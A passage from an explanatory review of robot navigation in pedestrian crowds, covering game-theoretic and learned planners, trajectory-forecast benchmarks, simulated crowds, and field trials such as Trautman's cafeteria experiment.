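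The cause is that BRNE keeps a separate distribution for each agent. A joint distribution can give high probability to the agents choosing opposite sides without fixing which side each one takes. In this example, a joint model with the same preferences and collision risk would put only about 2% of its probability on a clash. BRNE searches for the separate distributions closest to that joint model, because its total differs from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them only by a constant. But separate distributions cannot represent the link between the two agents' choices. The joint model doesn't solve the robot's problem either, because it gives the two ways of passing equal probability and the robot still has to pick one.

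A clash becomes less likely if the robot and Ben have different preferences. Suppose the robot starts with a 60% probability of taking the window side and Ben has no preference. After the first round, the robot's probability is still 60% and Ben's falls to 31%. After the second, the robot's is 87% and Ben's is 5%, and they settle at about 99% and 2%. The chance of a clash falls from 50% to 3%, but only because the penalty for clashing is heavy enough. With a collision risk of 1 instead of 4, the chance falls only to 48%. Sun and colleagues set their robot's risk function by trial and error.

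Now suppose both lean 60% towards the windows. BRNE reweights the robot first. Since Ben will probably be by the windows, the robot shifts towards the doors, which lets Ben settle by the windows. The robot ends up on the door side with a probability of about 97%, and Ben on the window side with a probability of about 98%. But the result depends on who is reweighted first. If Ben reasons in the same way but starts with himself, he reaches a different equilibrium, in which he takes the door side, and the two clash about 94% of the time.

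Replanning often fixes this. Once Ben has visibly moved towards the doors, his new direction becomes his preferred path, and the robot's next plan can move it back towards the windows. Small differences also help, because a sample of 200 paths seldom splits exactly evenly between two sides, and with a heavy collision penalty, each round enlarges the imbalance. But Ben replans as well, and if both correct themselves at the same moment, they face each other again on the opposite side.

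Siebinga and Abbink (2025), in *Can a mobile robot learn from a pedestrian model*, call this the "sidewalk salsa". *A Model of the Sidewalk Salsa* (2024), an earlier paper by Siebinga, reproduces it in simulation under certain symmetrical conditions. The salsa becomes less likely if the walkers differ in position or character, or expect to pass on compatible sides, as people may where custom favours one side. Most real encounters involve some such difference, so preferred paths and replanning should usually be enough. These methods are weakest when two similar walkers meet head-on in a narrow space.

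### Picking a side and showing it

A robot can avoid much of the trouble by choosing early and then not changing its mind. The planner in *Winding Through* does this with a measure of how far the robot has got in passing somebody. Imagine a line from the robot to a person walking towards it. As they pass, the line swings round, anticlockwise if they pass on the right and clockwise if they pass on the left. The winding number λ is the total swing divided by a full turn. The planner adds this cost for the n people in front of the robot:

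J_p = −(1/n) · Σ λ_i²

Because λ is squared, swings in either direction lower the cost equally. Driving straight at somebody produces no swing. Changing sides halfway undoes some of the swing, so doing it raises the cost more as the two get closer.

The planner assumes that people will keep moving at a constant velocity, so it does not predict that anybody will cooperate. In simulations and in laboratory tests with a robot that balances on a ball, it kept significantly further from people than the comparison planners did, at similar speeds. A robot that simply behaves consistently can therefore achieve part of what seems to require a joint model.

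Siebinga and Abbink go further and use the robot's movements to inform the other walker. Their objection to game theory is too broad. They say it assumes that players keep their plans to themselves, which makes sense for people trying to win, but it can also describe signals between players with shared interests, such as Ada and Ben, who both gain if each knows the other's plan. The objection does apply to BRNE, which takes people's current directions into account but doesn't choose the robot's path to communicate with them.

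Two robots learned through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more. They practised on a simulated pavement 2.5 m wide, against a pedestrian who judges from a robot's position and heading where it will pass. If her sense of risk exceeds a threshold, she changes her plan. One robot earned rewards mainly for getting along the pavement safely. The other also lost a small amount of reward whenever the pedestrian felt at risk.

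The comparison robot, which reacts only to nearby people, stayed in the middle until it was close to the pedestrian and nearly always raised her risk to her threshold. The first trained robot picked a side early. The second waited until it was near enough for its heading to matter to her, then steered visibly away. Almost none of the pedestrians who met the second robot reached their threshold, and they hardly had to steer or sidestep. None of the 600 test encounters ended in a collision.

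The result depends on whether real people use the same cues, and Siebinga and Abbink acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the pedestrian model against human behaviour. Both robots also swerved unnecessarily before they reached the pedestrian.

### Learning from a simulated crowd

Reinforcement learning can also handle whole crowds without an explicit theory of cooperation. If simulated people make room for the robot during training, it can learn to use that room.

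An early example is CADRL (2017), which Shen, Gupta and colleagues (2026) survey in *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments*. Its network takes in information about the robot and nearby agents, such as their relative positions, velocities and sizes, and estimates how good the situation is, based on a reward for reaching the goal, a penalty for collisions and the time still needed. At each step, the robot predicts where everyone would be a moment later for each of a set of possible velocities, then takes the velocity that leads to the best-rated situation.

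For that one step, CADRL assumes that the others keep their present velocities. It can account for cooperation only through the ratings. If agents in training usually step aside at the last moment, the network learns not to rate being close to someone so poorly. *Winding Through* describes training a later version for the ball-balancing robot, first with two to four agents and then with two to ten. The researchers added a reward for progress and a penalty for leaning too far.

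A policy trained this way can fail when the crowd or the space changes. In Sun and colleagues' simulation with five people, the version of CADRL they tested collided in 96% of runs. They suggest that the test environment differed too much from its training environment.

Other learned policies don't need separate measurements of each person. The network in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* receives a laser scan, the robot's velocity and its next waypoint, and outputs a new velocity. The researchers tested it in a simulated corridor, supermarket and airport, and counted a robot as frozen if it moved forward at less than 0.2 m/s for ten seconds. Depending on the scene, a conventional planner froze in 65% to 84% of runs, and the learned policy froze in 5% to 17%.

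Yet the learned planner reached its goal in only 4% to 24% of runs, because people blocked the robot's view and it lost track of where it was. When the researchers gave the robot a way to find its position again, it reached its goal in 61% to 68% of runs, but it also froze somewhat more often in the supermarket and the airport.

A policy that freezes less may have learned to expect cooperation or, as Sun and colleagues point out, only to steer well around moving obstacles. It would behave differently in each case when nobody makes room, but its success rate in one kind of crowd isn't enough to tell which it has learned.

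### Learning from recorded pedestrians

Researchers can instead fit a joint model to recordings of people making room for one another. Vemula, Muelling and Oh (2017) do this in *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* to replace the hand-written interaction term in interacting Gaussian processes.

One joint model places a small grid around each pedestrian and counts how many others are in each cell. For every possible destination, it learns from recordings how people's velocities vary with these counts. It can learn, for example, that someone heading for the exit slows down when the cell in front is full, and that people behind her make little difference. To forecast, the model first infers each person's likely destination from her track so far, then predicts everyone's movements together. It includes the robot as another agent with a known destination, and the robot follows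 its own most probable predicted path. In tests on pedestrian video, the model's longer forecasts were more accurate than those of an existing method.

The robot does what a person in its place would probably do. That makes its movements familiar to people, but the recordings contain only people reacting to people, so using them for a robot assumes that pedestrians will treat it as another pedestrian. The grid also shows where neighbours are but not whether they have noticed anyone.

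### Training among people who may not respond

People in a simulated crowd may or may not react to the robot. Liu and colleagues trained their robot among people who ignored it. In *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (September 2026), Shen, Chen and colleagues object that a robot trained this way never experiences people's reactions. But if everyone in training always reacts, the robot will be unprepared for people who don't.

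The simulated people therefore differ, each with a certain probability of responding to the robot when it is within view. While a person is responding, ORCA makes her avoid both the robot and the other people. Otherwise she avoids only the other people. The simulator changes her state only after several consecutive random draws agree, so she doesn't switch constantly.

The network's inputs don't identify which people are responding to the robot. They include the robot's position, size, speed, heading and goal, and the positions of nearby people relative to it, but not those people's velocities. The network has a memory, so it can infer from successive positions how people are moving and whether they are making room. Attention layers combine this information and learn how much weight to give each person in the decision.

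The robot earns 10 points for reaching its goal and 4 for every metre of progress. It loses 20 for a collision, up to 2.5 per step for coming within 25 cm of somebody, and 0.025 for every step it takes. Training starts with a crowd that responds 80% of the time on average. The researchers lower this figure whenever the robot succeeds consistently, until nobody responds.

They tested the robot over 500 runs in each condition. The table gives success rates among 20 people.

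| Average chance that a person in view responds | H2INT | Liu and colleagues' method | ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 99% | 92% | 97% |
| 50% | 97% | 86% | 91% |
| 30% | 94% | 82% | 78% |
| 0% | 95% | 89% | 69% |

ORCA relies heavily on other people doing half the work of avoiding a collision, while H2INT hardly relies on this. Among 30 people who never responded to the robot, H2INT still succeeded in 88% of runs, compared with 70% for Liu and colleagues' method. H2INT also reached its goal in at least 91% of runs in layouts it had not trained on.

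At least one of the comparison figures looks wrong. An older learned policy, DS-RNN, has identical results on all six measures at response rates of 50% and 0%, which is very unlikely by chance. The only result from a real robot is a single run through an exhibition venue without a collision.

H2INT's results are better evidence for learning to manage without people's cooperation than for relying on it. Its training ends among people who never respond, and it succeeds about as often at a response rate of zero as at 30%. A responsive crowd mainly saves time, with trips averaging 13.4 seconds at a 70% response rate and 14.5 seconds at zero. The reward has no penalty for making people change course, which was also true of the robot that could yell at people.

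### How much cooperation to expect

Game-theoretic and learned planners are open to the same objection, that they build in a standard of cooperation people never agreed to. In BRNE, the robot and the person give the same weight to a possible collision between them. A learned policy gets its standard from the simulated crowd or recorded people it was trained on. The participants in Stratton and colleagues' experiment often did less than their share to avoid collisions, and at one of its two sites their movements on average made a collision with the robot slightly more likely.

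One reply is to keep the joint model but let people contribute less. BRNE could do this if each agent had its own weight for collision risk. The proof would still work if each agent's departure from its preferred paths were divided by that weight in the total. Suppose the robot and Ben both lean towards the windows, and a clash counts as 0.5 for Ben but still as 4 for the robot. The game then has only one equilibrium, whoever goes first, because Ben barely adjusts and the robot has to fit in with him.

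Even with unequal weights, though, the robot can't know in advance which side Ben will take, so it has to watch where he goes. In that equilibrium, he takes the window side 64% of the time and the robot takes the door side 67% of the time, so they would still clash in 45% of encounters if neither learned anything more.

Another reply is to estimate each person's cooperation during the encounter. *AVOCADO* (Martinez-Baselga, Sebastián and colleagues, 2024) starts from a method like ORCA but drops the assumption that the other agent will make half the adjustment needed to avoid a collision. The robot continually adjusts its own share according to how cooperative the other agent appears. This also lets it avoid the deadlocks that symmetrical encounters cause in such methods. In simulations that mixed cooperative and uncooperative agents, it succeeded more often and arrived sooner than existing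 planners.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds*, classify people as cooperative or uncooperative based on their recent movements, and let the robot pass closer to the cooperative ones. A policy trained by reinforcement learning decides how far ahead to plan, because looking too far ahead can make the robot overcautious when people are unpredictable. The robot still predicts that everyone will keep their present velocity, so cooperation affects the safety margins and how far ahead the robot plans, but not the predicted paths.

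They tested the robot among 20 simulated people and compared it with Liu and colleagues' method. When ten of the 20 cooperated, the robot succeeded in 96.4% of runs, compared with 89.6% for Liu and colleagues' method, and had half as many collisions. When nobody cooperated, it succeeded in 87.6% of runs, compared with 82.8%, because it ran out of time less often (0.8% of runs, compared with 7.2%). However, it collided slightly more often (11.6%, compared with 10.0%).

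The drawback was that the robot came closer to people. When none of the people were cooperative, it spent 26% of the time inside their safety distance, compared with 13% for Liu and colleagues' method. With ten cooperative people, the figures were 20% and 12%. Among real people, the robot would have frozen less but intruded more on their space.

Classifying people is also easier in a simulator, where data on who is reacting to the robot can provide the correct labels for training. On a real pavement, the robot may have to edge closer to find out who reacts to it, as Isele's merging car does.

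## What navigation benchmarks measure

Testing a robot among real people is slow and expensive, so researchers test most forecasters and planners on recordings of pedestrians or in simulated crowds. Recorded people never react to the robot, while simulated people nearly always do, so the two kinds of test can detect different failures.

### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually score a forecast by its distance from what the person did. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between predicted and actual positions over the forecast period. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the end of that period:

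ADE = (1/T) · Σ ‖p̂_t − p_t‖

FDE = ‖p̂_T − p_T‖

Here p̂_t is the predicted position at step t, p_t is the actual position, and T is the number of steps.

Most papers report these errors on two sets of video recordings, ETH and UCY. Together they contain 1,950 pedestrians in five scenes (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019, *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*). The forecaster receives eight positions covering 3.2 seconds and predicts the next twelve, covering 4.8 seconds. Researchers train it on four scenes and test it on the fifth.

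Neither error includes direction, so forecasts with the same score can lead a robot to freeze or to push in. Suppose a robot needs a gap of 1.0 m between a person and a wall, and the forecast of her position is off by 0.3 m throughout, which gives an ADE of 0.3 m. If she will leave 1.1 m but the forecast puts her too close to the wall, the planner calculates 0.8 m and the robot stops. If she will leave 0.8 m but the forecast puts her too far from the wall, the planner calculates 1.1 m and the robot drives into her path.

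Averaging also hides rare events. In another invented example, 95 of 100 people walk straight on and five step aside to make room. One model is off by 0.20 m for every person. A second model is off by 1.2 m for the five who step aside but by only 0.14 m for the others. Its average error is 0.193 m, so it ranks above the first model, which predicted the stepping aside much better.

### Constant velocity against neural networks

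Schöller and colleagues found that constant-velocity prediction, which needs no training, did better on ETH and UCY than the neural networks they compared it with. Its ADE was 0.39 m and its FDE 0.83 m, while the best network that gives a single forecast had errors of 0.44 m and 0.91 m.

Other networks give many forecasts, usually 20, and researchers score only the one closest to the person's actual path. For a fair comparison, Schöller and colleagues made 20 versions of the constant-velocity forecast by rotating it by random angles. The best of these had an ADE of 0.28 m, compared with 0.32 m for the best network.

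Part of the explanation is that the networks had learned how people move in particular places. In four of the scenes most people walk across the image, but in the fifth, outside a hotel, most walk up or down it. A simple network had an average displacement error (ADE) of 1.59 m on the hotel scene. When the researchers trained it on relative movements and randomly rotated the training paths, the error fell to 0.30 m.

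Schöller and colleagues also tested whether information about other people improves predictions. Without this information, the simple network had an average ADE of 0.42 m. Adding the recent paths of the 12 nearest people raised it to 0.47 m, and using those people's true future paths instead gave 0.44 m. They conclude that interactions are either unpredictable or too small to affect the average much. A low ADE on these recordings is therefore weak evidence that a model captures how people make room for one another.

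Newer networks are more accurate than constant velocity on ETH and UCY. *TrajEvo* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2025) lists a best-of-20 ADE of 0.47 m for constant velocity and 0.20 m for the network MoFlow. Its constant-velocity figure is much higher than Schöller and colleagues' 0.28 m. One possible reason is that the earlier study included people with as few as two future positions, so forecast errors for them had little time to grow. For single forecasts, *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba* (2026) reports an ADE of 0.29 m and an FDE of 0.51 m, although its network still rounds off sharp turns.

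The networks' lead over constant velocity shrinks in unfamiliar places. Zhao and colleagues took networks trained on ETH and UCY and tested them on SDD, a set of drone recordings. In one of the five training splits, the best-of-20 ADE was 16.3 pixels for constant velocity, 17.3 for MoFlow and 46.8 for the older network Trajectron++. Another recent network, EigenTrajectory, did slightly better than constant velocity, at 14.5 pixels. The lowest error, 12.2 pixels, came from simple forecasting rules that a language model had written and refined.

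Best-of-20 scores also measure only the most accurate of the 20 forecasts a planner would receive. *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* (2026) acknowledges that this scoring favours models that give many forecasts. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) points out that it can miss unrealistic forecasts among the rest. If the other 19 wrongly put a person in the robot's way, the robot may freeze, but the score stays the same. Some papers, including *Social-Mamba* (2026), call the best-of-many error simply ADE, so readers have to check which measure a paper means.

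### Planners among recorded people

To test a planner on recordings, researchers add a simulated robot and replay the movements of the people around it, who don't react to the robot. If the robot stops and someone behind it keeps walking, the test counts a collision that a real person would have avoided with one step. The total doesn't distinguish these collisions from those that are the planner's fault, such as when the robot cuts in front of somebody. Replays can therefore expose intrusion, but they exaggerate the danger of robots that rely on ordinary cooperation or stand still.

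Trautman and Patel compared planners with human walkers by replaying part of the ETH recordings. They chose a crowded part, with 150 pedestrians, because in much of ETH and UCY a planner can succeed by driving straight. As in Trautman's earlier test, they removed one pedestrian for each run and put the planner in her place. A test for freezing requires that a way through exists, and the removed pedestrian's own path showed that one did.

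The table shows their results over 181 runs of about 10 m each. In the recording, no two people came closer than 0.21 m.

| | Mean distance to nearest person | Runs closer than 0.21 m | Mean path length | Runs over 25% longer than the walker's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human walkers | 1.1 m | 0% | 8.7 m | – |
| Interacting Gaussian processes (2020 version) | 0.9 m | 5% | 8.9 m | 1% |
| Dynamic window approach | 0.6 m | 24% | 12.1 m | 48% |
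| SARL | 0.4 m | 17% | 8.3 m | 1% |

The dynamic window approach, the kind of planner RHINO used, took long detours and still came too close to people in almost a quarter of runs. SARL, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, took paths even shorter than the walkers' but left people little room. SARL would have ranked first in a test that recorded only path length.

SARL also shows how much a policy depends on its training crowd. Trautman and Patel trained it in five simulated environments and reported the best result. After training in a narrow corridor with 15 people, it froze in 71% of runs, taking paths more than 25% longer than the walker's. After training there with five people, it came within 0.21 m of a person in 21% of runs. SARL's designers had reported no collisions in their own simulations.

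The interacting model came closest to the human walkers. However, Trautman and Patel suggest using recordings only to rule out planners, because a planner that does badly on them will probably fail among people, but one that does well won't necessarily work.

In recordings made from a robot, people could see the robot and react to it, but only on the path it took, so a replay cannot show how they would have responded to another path. JRDB, a widely used example, comes from a mobile robot in indoor spaces and pedestrian areas. *Legs Over Arms* (2026) reports that this robot often stood still or moved through sparse outdoor areas. A forecaster can do well on such data with little knowledge of how people negotiate space with a moving robot.

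People's reactions also depend on the robot. *ACME* (2026) describes recordings made in several countries with several robots, some of which could speak to pedestrians. Operators of a four-legged robot 40 cm tall used the warning "Attention! Robot here" in a wider range of crowd conditions than operators of a robot 1.33 m tall, which was easier to notice. Two learned navigation models, ViNT and NoMaD, matched the operators' paths less closely on these recordings than on SCAND, an older set that was part of their training data. The average error at the end of a predicted path rose from 0.46 m on SCAND to 0.85 m on the new recordings for ViNT, and from 0.79 m to 1.44 m for NoMaD.

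### Crowds that follow rules

Simulated people can respond to whatever path the robot takes, but they respond according to their programmer's rules. One common rule is the social force model, which treats each person as a particle that others push away:

acceleration = (v_pref − v) / τ + Σ pushes

Here v_pref is her preferred walking velocity, v is her current velocity, and τ sets how quickly she returns to her preferred velocity. The pushes come from nearby people and walls and grow stronger as she approaches them. If she prefers 1.3 m/s but is walking at 1.0 m/s, and τ is half a second, she speeds up at 0.6 m/s² unless an equal push from someone ahead cancels it.

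The model produces plausible-looking crowds but can forecast individuals' movements poorly. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison on ETH and UCY, its average displacement error was 1.06 m, about twice that of a constant-velocity model. Different settings might reduce this error.

The other common rule is ORCA, in which each agent makes half the adjustment. For each pair, it finds u, the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent a collision within a set time. A person's new velocity v must include at least half of this change:

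(v − (v_now + u/2)) · n ≥ 0

Here v_now is her present velocity and n is the direction of the change.

A simulated person compensates if the other agent doesn't do its half of the avoiding. Suppose she and a robot would collide unless their velocities change sideways by a total of 0.4 m/s. She contributes 0.2 m/s. If the robot contributes nothing, 0.2 m/s is still missing at the next update, so she adds half of that, 0.1 m/s, then 0.05 m/s, then 0.025 m/s. If the total required stays about the same, she has done 94% of the avoiding after four updates.

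In simulation, an agent that never avoided anybody was safer among ORCA agents than one that followed ORCA itself. Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023) report this finding from the survey *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* in their paper *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, and attribute it to simulated people who give way too readily. The usual safety scores are based on collisions and distances, so a robot can score well because the people around it avoid it. On a real pavement, the same robot would intrude on anyone who had not noticed it or could not move.

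The choice of simulated people can matter more than the choice of planner. *Winding Through* tests eight planners with three simulated people who follow either ORCA or CADRL, a learned policy. The planners' average closest distances ranged from 0.64 to 0.83 m among the ORCA people and from 0.88 to 1.17 m among the CADRL people, so every planner kept further from the CADRL people than any planner did from the ORCA people. Robots using ORCA or CADRL were generally faster than the paper's new planner in simulation, but CADRL's advantage disappeared in the laboratory.

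Simulated people can also be too easy to predict. Poddar and colleagues found that, in a crowd simulated with ORCA, assuming constant velocity gave more accurate predictions than a network trained on real pedestrians, probably because ORCA agents often walk in perfectly straight lines. They also cite work by Fraichard and Levesy on two common assumptions in simulators, that every agent knows everything around it and that all agents behave alike. These assumptions produce movements that would be unsafe on a real robot.

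Simulation can still expose freezing. If a robot stops among simulated people who reliably make room, its planner has probably failed to allow for their reactions. To detect intrusion, a simulation must either include people who sometimes fail to respond to the robot, as H2INT's training crowd does, or measure how much people had to adjust to make room for it.

### Measuring who gives way

*Responsibility and Engagement* (Probst, Wenzel and Dasi, 2025) proposes two measures of how each party affects a conflict. Responsibility is the share of the conflict that a party removes by changing speed or direction, and engagement is the share that it adds.

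The calculation starts from the distance d at which two agents would pass if both kept their present velocities. With r₁ and r₂ as their radii, the conflict potential is:

CP = max(0, 1 − d / (r₁ + r₂))

The conflict is 1 when the agents are heading for the same spot and 0 when they would just miss each other. The method multiplies it by a weight that rises from 0 to 1 over the 12 seconds before the agents are closest. At every step, it recalculates the conflict as if one agent had kept its previous velocity, and the difference between the two values is that agent's contribution. Some of the conflict builds up simply because the agents are getting closer, and the method counts any conflict that neither agent resolves as resolved by time.

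When a simulated robot and a woman called Alice met head-on and only Alice moved aside, her Responsibility was 100%. When both followed the same social force model, each had 50%. In another test, the robot drove between Alice and her companion Bob, and its Responsibility was 41% towards Alice and 25% towards Bob. Its Engagement with Bob was 56%, because avoiding Alice had turned it towards him. When the robot instead passed both people on the outside, it avoided the conflict with Bob.

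Probst and colleagues then sent three kinds of robot through a 10 m square space with 20 simulated people, 50 times each. When the robot never changed speed or direction, the people's median Responsibility was about 99%. A robot that could detect people only within 1 m had a median of 3%, and one that followed the same social force model as the people had 33%. The people were programmed to avoid the robot, so the 99% doesn't estimate how real pedestrians would behave. It does show that the measure detects one-sided avoidance, which doesn't appear in collision counts.

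A low Responsibility score doesn't always indicate bad conduct. For example, Alice has no duty to avoid a robot overtaking her from behind, because she can't see it. The weighting also undervalues early avoidance. Suppose a robot removes half of the conflict potential six seconds before the closest moment, and Alice removes the other half three seconds before it. The robot gets 40% of the Responsibility and Alice gets 60%, although they changed the passing distance equally.

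A bigger gap is that the measure can miss freezing. If a robot meets someone head-on and brakes, the predicted passing distance stays at zero, so the robot gets no Responsibility score for braking. Once it has stopped, the method treats standing still as the robot's normal behaviour. A robot stuck in a corridor while everybody walks round it can therefore score zero, just like one that drives straight at people. Benchmarks that use this measure also need to record the robot's stops and delays.

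### Scoring forecasts and planners on the road

Driving forecasts have another scoring problem, because vehicles' movements have to fit together. Suppose two cars approach a crossing, and one goes while the other waits. A forecaster produces two versions of the scene, one in which both go and one in which both wait. Separate scoring uses the best forecast for each car, so the error is zero, because each car's actual movement appears in one of the versions. Joint scoring uses the same version for both cars. If going and waiting lead to positions 20 m apart, each version is correct for one car and 20 m off for the other, so the average final error is 10 m.

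A planner that uses these forecasts has to account for which movements occur together, so the joint score is more relevant to it. Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) compared driving forecasters on the *STEP* platform and found that modelling vehicles jointly matters for predicting interactions, and that current models are vulnerable when conditions differ from those in training.

Closed-loop tests, in which the planner's actions change what it meets next, can also use either replayed or reactive traffic. Replayed cars don't brake when the tested car slows down in front of them or open a gap when it tries to merge, so a planner can be penalized for collisions after a cautious stop or a reasonable merge. Reactive traffic removes these false collisions, but if the simulated drivers brake for anyone who cuts in, a planner can score well by forcing its way through.

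A benchmark's results also depend on its mix of situations. Including the car's plan in the forecasts helped INTERACT in lane changes but hardly helped across a broader set of hard scenarios, so a benchmark with few negotiations would not have shown the benefit.

High closed-loop scores don't show that a program is predicting anyone, either. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined driving programs trained on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which has more than 400,000 recorded scenes, mostly uneventful. One program, trained by reinforcement learning, covered an average of 99% of the distance to its goals. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read predictions of other vehicles' positions from the programs' internal activity. In near-collisions, these predictions often came too late.

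Jeon and colleagues also removed other vehicles at random, which should have made driving easier, but the programs drove worse. They had apparently relied on surrounding traffic in ways unrelated to avoiding it. When the researchers corrected mistaken predictions inside the networks, the programs' plans became safer. The overall driving score did not show that better predictions would have helped in those cases.

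### What the evaluation guidelines recommend

No single number can cover all this, so *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023), which a journal published in 2025, recommends reporting many. Its list includes success, collisions and timeouts, along with several measures that bear on freezing and intrusion:

| Measure | What it can detect | What it leaves open |
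|---|---|---|
| Stalled time | A robot that is barely moving | Whether it had a workable way forward |
| Failure to progress | A robot that gets no closer to its goal for a set period | Whether waiting was sensible |
| Path length | Detours | Whether the detour was necessary |
| Space compliance | Time spent within a set distance of somebody, such as 0.5 m | Who approached whom |
| Minimum time to collision | A robot and a person on course to collide soon | Who changed course |
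| Aggregated time | Slow journeys for a chosen group of agents | How long they would have taken without the robot |

Together, these measures cover the symptoms of both freezing and pushing in. But a researcher who calls a stop freezing also has to show that the robot could have kept going. Comparing the robot with the pedestrian Trautman and Patel removed is one way to show this, and running several planners in the same scene can be another.

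Intrusion is harder to measure by distance, because people may move out of the way long before the robot is near. *ACME* gives examples from two sites in Japan, where people walked with suitcase-shaped robots and said "Excuse me" when they thought they had disturbed somebody. Often nobody was close to the robot at the time, because pedestrians had already changed course. Space compliance would have counted these as good encounters. The responsibility metric could detect the change of course if it came within the 12 seconds before the robot and pedestrian were closest.

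Aggregated time is the only measure in the table that can directly show how much the robot delays other people, and only if the researcher includes them in the group. Measuring this delay also requires a comparison run without the robot. That is easy in a simulator, but the measured delay then depends on how the simulated people behave.

The guidelines treat the opinions of people who encountered the robot as the best evidence of its social performance, and recommend surveys that researchers have checked for reliability and bias. They also warn against testing mainly on colleagues. Some robots that did well around their developers later collided with visitors, probably because the developers had unknowingly learned to keep out of the way.

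## Experiments with robots among people

Recordings and simulations cannot settle whether people make room for a robot, or whether a robot moves better when it forecasts their movement better, so both questions need trials with real people. The results of the two largest trials seem to conflict. In a cafeteria in California, a robot whose planner assumed people would cooperate needed far fewer emergency stops than one whose planner predicted each person's movement separately. In laboratory workspaces in Michigan and Toulouse, forecasts that assumed cooperation had no clear advantage, and people often did not cooperate.

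### Lunchtime in a cafeteria

Trautman tested interacting Gaussian processes for about three months in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. His thesis reported the trial in 2013, and a journal paper followed in 2015. The robot had to cross 6 m of floor between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain, where people crossed in all directions. At busy times there was more than one person per square metre. Signs at the doors warned people about the robot, but nobody told them how to behave around it.

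Ceiling cameras tracked everybody, so the results did not depend on the robot's own sensors. The robot moved at no more than 0.3 m/s and replanned about ten times a second, considering only the five people it was most likely to hit. Trautman collected 488 runs. In 126 of them, the planner inferred where each person was heading, treated their most probable path as fixed, and planned around it. The planner used the cooperation model with a single destination for each person in 89 runs, and with several possible destinations in 108. In another 80, the robot drove straight ahead and a reactive planner chose only its speed. In the remaining 85, six people took turns driving the robot by remote control.

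Trautman could not let the robot hit anyone, so he counted emergency stops instead of collisions. He followed the robot within a few metres on every run. If it came within 1 m of a person or a wall, and neither the robot nor the person seemed to be doing anything to avoid a collision, he stopped it and counted the run as unsafe. With separate predictions, 63% of runs were unsafe, compared with 28% with the cooperation model and 19% when that model also allowed for several destinations. The separate-prediction planner allowed for several destinations too, yet it did much worse than the cooperation model that did not.

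Many of the unsafe runs happened along the walls. The separate-prediction planner found few openings in the middle of a busy floor, so it often sent the robot slowly round the edge. The robot could not steer precisely enough to follow a wall safely, and it tracked its position only by measuring how far its wheels had turned, which may have made this worse. The 63% therefore isn't the rate at which the robot nearly hit people, and it would probably have been lower with more precise steering. The detours are still a form of freezing, because a planner that expected cooperation often found a way through the middle.

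The planners also met different crowds. Trautman's counts, grouped here into three levels of crowding, show how much this matters.

| Crowd | Unsafe runs, separate predictions | Unsafe runs, cooperation model | Unsafe runs, cooperation model with several destinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsest | 0 of 11 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 16 |
| Medium | 29 of 57 (51%) | 7 of 33 (21%) | 10 of 71 (14%) |
| Densest (above roughly half a person per square metre) | 51 of 58 (88%) | 18 of 24 (75%) | 11 of 21 (52%) |

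Almost half of the runs with separate predictions took place in the densest crowds, compared with about a fifth of the runs with the full cooperation model. If the full cooperation model had faced the same mix of crowds as the separate-prediction planner, about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe, judging by its record at each density. The simpler cooperation model would have had about 42%. After this adjustment, cooperation still roughly halves the unsafe runs, compared with a cut of more than two thirds in the unadjusted results. These estimates are rough because some densities had only two or three runs.

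Trautman found that all the planners consistently failed above 0.8 people per square metre, when people stand nearly shoulder to shoulder. In the densest crowds, all 8 runs with separate predictions were unsafe, as were 5 of 7 with the simpler cooperation model and both runs with the full one. The people steering the robot by remote control also found such crowds extremely hard.

The reactive planner froze most clearly. In dense crowds it barely moved until people had left, and it completed no run at an average density above 0.55 people per square metre. The separate-prediction planner was reasonably quick in the runs it completed, mainly because during those runs the crowd happened to leave an opening. At most densities, the full cooperation model was nearly as fast as the human drivers.

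A weakness of the trial is that Trautman, who had designed the cooperation model, also decided when to stop the robot. He almost certainly knew which planner was running, because one of them kept the robot close to the walls. He also acknowledges that his presence behind the robot probably affected the crowd. The same doubt applies to a later test in a busy science museum, where Zhu and colleagues saw no collisions or freezing in 20 trials. Their robot moved only while a supervisor held its handle, and visitors may have been making room for the supervisor.

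Trautman also didn't measure how far people moved aside. He inferred their cooperation from the robot's success, so the trial shows that a planner that models cooperation did better, but not how much people cooperated with it.

### A better forecast without better driving

Poddar and colleagues varied only the planner's forecasting method. Their robot, which balances on a ball, crossed a 3.6 m by 4.5 m laboratory space at a preferred speed of 0.8 m/s. One version of the planner used constant-velocity prediction. Two others used S-GAN, a neural network that forecasts everyone's paths together, including the robot's. One of these used a single sampled forecast and the other used 20.

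The experiment had three situations. In the cooperative one, three people and the robot crossed between the corners, and the people walked naturally. In the aggressive one, a single person was told to walk straight ahead without avoiding the robot. In the distracted one, a single person walked across and then quickly turned back. Each planner had 20 trials in the cooperative situation and ten in each of the others.

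| Average displacement error | Cooperative | Aggressive | Distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.39 m | 0.33 m | 0.46 m |
| S-GAN, one sample | 0.36 m | 0.39 m | 0.50 m |
| S-GAN, 20 samples | 0.26 m | 0.28 m | 0.35 m |

The 20-sample version predicted human movement best in all three situations, but the robot's closest distance to people and its time to the goal did not differ significantly between the planners. No planner clearly navigated better in the simulation either, where ORCA controlled the people's movement.

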